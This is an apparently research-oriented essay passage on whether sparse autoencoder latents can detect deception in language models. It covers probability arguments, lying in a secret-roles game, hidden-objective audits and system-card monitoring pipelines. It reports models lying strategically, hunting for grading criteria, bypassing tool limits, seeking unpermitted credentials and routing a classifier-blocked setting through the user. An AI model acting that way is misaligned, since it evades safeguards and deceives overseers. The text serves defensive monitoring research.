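If the dictionary splits a concept such as deception across several latents, a search will find only pieces of it. One latent might respond to flattery and another to invented excuses, with none for deception in general. Someone who finds both cannot tell how many other pieces they have missed. If the dictionary lacks the concept, the search will still return latents with related meanings, because the dictionary has thousands of latents and a few will be close. Another dictionary might contain the missing latent.

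If the model has no single feature for honesty, a better dictionary will not help find one. Ying and colleagues' probes for ordinary kinds of truth barely detected sycophantic lies, so latents for one kind of dishonesty may well miss the others.

These causes are hard to tell apart without labels, and the usual ways of searching have their own problems. The simplest is to read the text that activates each latent, but at one minute per latent, a dictionary of 16,384 takes 273 hours. Most people instead search automatic descriptions of the latents for words such as "deception". A language model writes each description from text that activates the latent. This is usually ordinary text, which often discusses lying but contains few cases in which the model being studied lies to achieve something. A keyword search therefore favours latents that respond to mentions of deception. It can also miss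 a latent that fires when the model being studied lies, if the latent's description is about something else.

Researchers can also compare average activations under two conditions, for example with and without a reason to lie. Nobody has to label individual answers, but the comparison picks up everything that differs between the conditions. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *The Secret Agenda*, using 149 prompts about insider trading. They sorted a Llama model's responses by whether it made the trade, then ranked latents by the difference in average activation between trades and refusals. The top latents had descriptions such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". These latents separate the two groups, but they would probably also fire on a legal trade.

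### Why a latent's silence is weak evidence

A latent that fires on deception can be useful even if it misses most deception, but the fact that it doesn't fire on an answer is then weak evidence of honesty. Suppose 10 percent of a model's answers are deceptive, and a latent fires on 40 percent of the deceptive answers and 5 percent of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it fires on 40 deceptive and 45 honest ones, so an answer on which it fires has a 47 percent chance of being deceptive. It doesn't fire on the other 60 deceptive and 855 honest answers, so the chance of deception among those is 6.6 percent, compared with 10 percent among all answers.

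Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

odds after = odds before × P(observation | deceptive) / P(observation | honest)

The odds of deception rise by a factor of 0.40/0.05 = 8 when the latent fires and fall to 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63, of their previous value when it doesn't. The table shows how the result depends on the latent's hit rate (the share of deceptive answers on which it fires) when the other figures stay the same.

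| Hit rate | Chance of deception after firing | Chance of deception after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 9.5% |
| 40% | 47% | 6.6% |
| 80% | 64% | 2.3% |
| 99% | 69% | 0.1% |

Even with a hit rate of 10 percent, a latent that fires nearly doubles the estimated probability of deception. The latent not firing is almost no evidence against deception, and becomes strong evidence only at very high hit rates.

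A search without labels cannot provide the hit rate. An upper limit on the false-alarm rate is easier to find if most answers are honest. In the example, the latent fires on 8.5 percent of all answers, so it cannot fire on more than 9.4 percent of the honest ones. Reviewing the 85 answers on which it fires would show how many are deceptive, but finding the deceptive answers it missed would require checking the other 915.

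Monitoring several latents helps, but it also raises more false alarms. If six latents have these rates and fire independently, the chance of deception falls from 10 to 0.7 percent when none of them fires. But at least one will fire on 26 percent of honest answers, and when at least one fires, the chance of deception is only 29 percent. Their misses are also unlikely to be independent, because a kind of deception that was rare in the dictionary's training text could be missing from all six.

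Latents can also stop firing while the concept they represent is still present, as happens in feature absorption. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, found a related problem in language models when they added as many as five compatible adjectives to a noun (e.g. "yellow shovel"). The set of active latents on the noun changed much more than a human reader would expect from the change in meaning. If latents worked like a list of properties, an adjective would add latents without removing any of the noun's. Dictionaries trained on artificial data could behave roughly this way if they were wide enough.

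Bolik and colleagues note that TopK autoencoders cannot keep all the old latents active while adding new ones, because the number of active latents is fixed. A deception latent found on short, simple lies might similarly fail to activate in a long transcript full of other content.

### Discovering concepts and acting on known ones

Some researchers, including Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) in *Position*, think autoencoders are better suited to finding concepts to investigate than to detecting or controlling a concept chosen in advance. The paper uses this distinction to explain why autoencoders have worked only in some applications. Researchers chose the concept beforehand in the classification and steering tests where autoencoders lost to simpler methods, but used autoencoders to find the concept in the successful applications.

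In one of their examples, researchers trained an autoencoder on numerical representations of news headlines, selected latents that predicted how much engagement a headline received, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about protests attract more readers. A researcher can test this without the latent by marking which headlines mention protests. An unreliable latent does little harm here because this check can reveal the problem, whereas in a deception detector every failure of the latent is an error.

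Honesty falls partly on each side of this distinction, because the general concept is known in advance but a researcher may not know which form of dishonesty to look for. Dishonesty is also harder to check for than a topic. Anyone can see whether a headline mentions protests, but whether an answer is a lie depends partly on the information available to the model. Latents are probably most useful when they lead researchers to a hypothesis that behaviour alone can confirm, such as that a model changes its answers for users who mention their credentials.

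Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone could accept their distinction and still think the most important problems involve known concepts. They also expect better methods may make autoencoders more competitive on those problems.

In a public discussion of Google DeepMind's results on harmful intent, Marks, co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, argued that even a perfect dictionary might not help a sparse probe generalise better than an ordinary probe. He thought a fairer test would let people read the latents and decide which ones a classifier may use. One of the researchers behind the results replied that the large gap between latents and probes still counted against autoencoders. He thought the gap suggested either that the dictionary had failed to find the right concepts or that harmful intent was not a real concept in the model.

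Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability comes from cases where no available data isolates the part of a model's reasoning that matters. In his example about honesty, a model might have one mechanism for giving the answer it thinks is correct and another for giving the answer the user thinks is correct. When the user is right, both produce the same answer, so labels for correctness cannot separate them. Someone who could recognise the latents for the user's opinion could remove them without data that separates the two mechanisms.

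Another participant doubted that this problem would arise often, since researchers could put the same effort into creating better data. That is sometimes possible in this example, as Ying and colleagues showed when they separated the two mechanisms by having users suggest wrong answers.

The evidence for having people select latents is also weaker than it first seemed. Marks and his co-authors had removed the influence of gender from a classifier trained on biographies, using latents, without data that isolated gender. It later turned out that deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks accepts that the task was easier than expected, and he is now less confident that the method will work on harder ones. When Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model remove irrelevant latents from their probes, the gains were small.

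### Latents during strategic lies

DeLeeuw and colleagues ran the most direct test of labelled deception latents, using a game in which lying is the easiest way to win. In the main version, the model plays the secret leader of the Fascist side. A prepared transcript takes the game to the sixth round, where two other players ask the model directly whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them. All 38 models tested lied at least once. The prompt told them to play ruthlessly to win, so the result does not show that they would lie without encouragement.

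In the Gemma Scope dictionaries, latents with descriptions such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most of the examples, although the model was clearly lying. Only one of the latents examined, described as relating to secrecy in interactions, fired reliably.

That latent may have responded to the game's subject, secret roles, rather than to the lie. To check, a researcher could give the model the role of a Liberal and leave the rest of the transcript unchanged, so that "I am a Liberal" would be true. If the latent fired just as often, it would be no use as a lie detector in this game.

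DeLeeuw and colleagues also adjusted more than 100 latents in Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model, including ones for lying, scheming and identity. They used a version of the game with snails and slugs instead of political parties. Turning down latents related to deception did not stop the model from falsely claiming to be a snail. The same method could stop it from mentioning bananas. There were a few exceptions:

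- Fully suppressing three latents at once occasionally prevented the lie, but the text became much less coherent.
- Strengthening a latent for linking words in formal declarations produced guilty confessions.
- Strengthening a latent for people falling for deception could make the model lie in response to prompts that otherwise produced honest answers.

The failure to prevent lying is limited evidence. Suppressing an inactive latent changes nothing, so if the deception latents in Llama were as inactive as those in Gemma, suppressing them could not have worked. DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that they ran few trials for most models. They also suggest that some latents may matter both for lying and for playing the game coherently, in which case the broken outputs could hide a real effect. Their results show that a latent with "deception" in its description can stay inactive during an obvious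 lie. They don't show whether the dictionary lacked a suitable latent or had one with a different description.

### Latents in audits and alignment assessments

Autoencoders have a better record when used to search for leads, though simpler methods sometimes do as well. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, describes a game in which investigators looked for an objective hidden in a language model. Autoencoders initially seemed among the best tools for this. Marks later reported that semantic search, which finds text by its meaning, also worked well. He concluded that training data was easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised. Outside investigators may not have access to that data, so latents could be more useful to them.

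Anthropic also uses latents when it assesses its own models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), a report published with the model, lists autoencoder features among its practical tools for investigating behaviour. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes a larger application, in which Anthropic monitored transcripts from the model's training. The process combined latents with several rounds of checking:

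1. An automated system created pairs of contrasting examples for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and evaluation awareness, and used them to choose latents. Researchers added others that they had noticed during earlier investigations.
2. They recorded each latent's highest activation in a transcript and flagged the transcript if this was in the top 1 percent relative to a calibration set.
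3. A Claude model grouped the flagged transcripts. The pipeline removed groups in which a latent had fired for an uninteresting reason, such as text about deception or a fictional character who deceives someone.
4. The pipeline then filtered the remaining groups for notable or concerning behaviour, and people reviewed the most worrying ones.

The checking is necessary because deception may be rare. Suppose one transcript in 1,000 is deceptive, and a latent flags 40 percent of the deceptive transcripts and 1 percent of the others. Only about 4 percent of its flags will then be correct.

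In one episode, a latent for strategic manipulation fired while the model searched a file system for the criteria used to grade its work. In another, latents for stealthy investigation and for bypassing security fired as the model got around limits on its tools. These are useful leads, but the published episodes are ones that the latents flagged, so they do not show how many deceptive episodes the latents missed.

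A latent's firing does not show what the model intended either. In one case, a safety classifier blocked the model from adding a dangerous setting to a script, and the model planned to have the user add it instead. Latents for evasion, secrecy and policy violations fired, although the text mentioned none of these. But a separate tool that turns activations into written summaries indicated that the model regarded its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the latents tracked the circumvention and not a belief that it was wrong. The summaries can contain invented details, so this evidence is not conclusive.

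Steering experiments can be just as hard to interpret. When the model was searching for login credentials it had not been given, strengthening a latent for unsafe and risky code made it refuse to continue. Weakening the latent also reduced the searching, because the model did not consider that approach and used ordinary means instead. In some other cases, moderate strengthening increased the misbehaviour and further strengthening reduced it. A researcher who tested only one strength could conclude either that such a latent promotes misconduct or that it prevents it, depending on the strength chosen.

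The two groups may have got different results partly because they chose their latents differently. DeLeeuw and colleagues relied on descriptions, while Anthropic used contrasting examples, which are a kind of label. Anthropic's evidence therefore supports using latents with a small amount of labelled data more than searching without any.

### Random dictionaries and noisy benchmarks

A latent with a sensible description is weaker evidence than it appears, because partly random dictionaries also produce such latents. Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, then versions with some parts frozen or constrained. One version kept the decoder directions at random values, and another kept the encoder directions at random values. A third let each decoder direction move only while its cosine with its random starting point was at least 0.8. The table gives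 their summary scores.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classification with few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Precise edits to the model's answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results mean that high scores on these measures are weak evidence that a latent matches a feature the model uses. They do not mean that trained dictionaries are random, because an encoder that learns freely can find useful times to fire even if its decoder directions are fixed. The third restriction also leaves plenty of room for learning, since a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 along a perpendicular direction.

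The test on artificial data described earlier gives another reason not to conclude that a model is honest because its dictionary shows no sign of deception. A TopK autoencoder recovered 43 percent of the true features, compared with at most 9 percent for the other three types, but all four mainly recovered the most frequent ones. Strategic deception by the model is probably rare in the text used to train dictionaries, so it could easily be among the features they miss. However, the test may be harder than recovering features from a real model, because it packed 3,200 random features into 100 dimensions, where a feature typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.4 to its closest neighbour.

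Benchmarks are also a poor guide to which dictionary to search. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports how much one Gemma-2-2B dictionary's scores changed when only the test's random seed changed. For a difference between two scores to be reliable, it had to be at least 0.035 on the standard test of single latents and 0.016 on automatic interpretability. By this standard, the 0.03 gap in interpretability between trained and partly random dictionaries is probably real, but a 0.03 gap in classification could be noise if it came from a single run of the single-latent test.

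Two of the benchmarks had a more basic problem. At some settings, their scores got worse as a dictionary trained for longer. Scores on one of them, spurious correlation removal, are therefore poor evidence about whether removing latents can remove an unwanted concept. That benchmark is based on the method Marks and his co-authors applied to biographies.

The most reliable test used Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets and could detect differences of 0.004 with single latents, but even it did not reliably distinguish similar designs. The study trained four versions of a Matryoshka autoencoder with three random seeds each, and on several other measures a different version scored best with each seed. A researcher looking for honesty latents should therefore search several dictionaries rather than rely on the one with the best score.

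### A workable procedure

Latents are most useful for proposing what to test, while labelled examples and interventions can confirm it. A search for deception latents could proceed as follows:

1. **Build a small test set before choosing latents.** It should contain deceptive answers and honest ones with the same topic, wording and incentives. In the game of secret roles, the same claim can be a lie for one player and true for another.
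2. **Collect candidates from several sources.** These can include descriptions, differences in activation and unusual firings in real transcripts. Running the same search on a partly random dictionary shows how many convincing candidates appear there too.
3. **Read the text on which each candidate fires.** Latents that respond mainly to fiction, the subject of the prompt or words about lying are poor candidates.
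4. **Measure hit and false-alarm rates on examples that played no part in the selection.** If a latent fires on 20 of 50 deceptive answers, its hit rate is probably between 26 and 54 percent, which is good enough for leads. Using silence as evidence of honesty requires much more. A latent would have to fire on 59 deceptive answers out of 59 to show with 95 percent confidence that its hit rate is above 95 percent, and even then only for the kinds of deception in the test set.
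5. **Train an ordinary probe on the same labels.** If it detects deception better, it should be the detector. The latent may still have been valuable for suggesting what to label.
6. **Strengthen and weaken the latent by several amounts.** The researcher should count lies, refusals and incoherent answers separately, and compare the effects with equally large changes to other active latents.
7. **Review silent cases as well as flagged ones.** A random sample can reveal common kinds of deception that the latent misses. Rare kinds may never appear in such a sample, so the researcher also needs to create examples of them, for instance by giving the model new reasons to lie.
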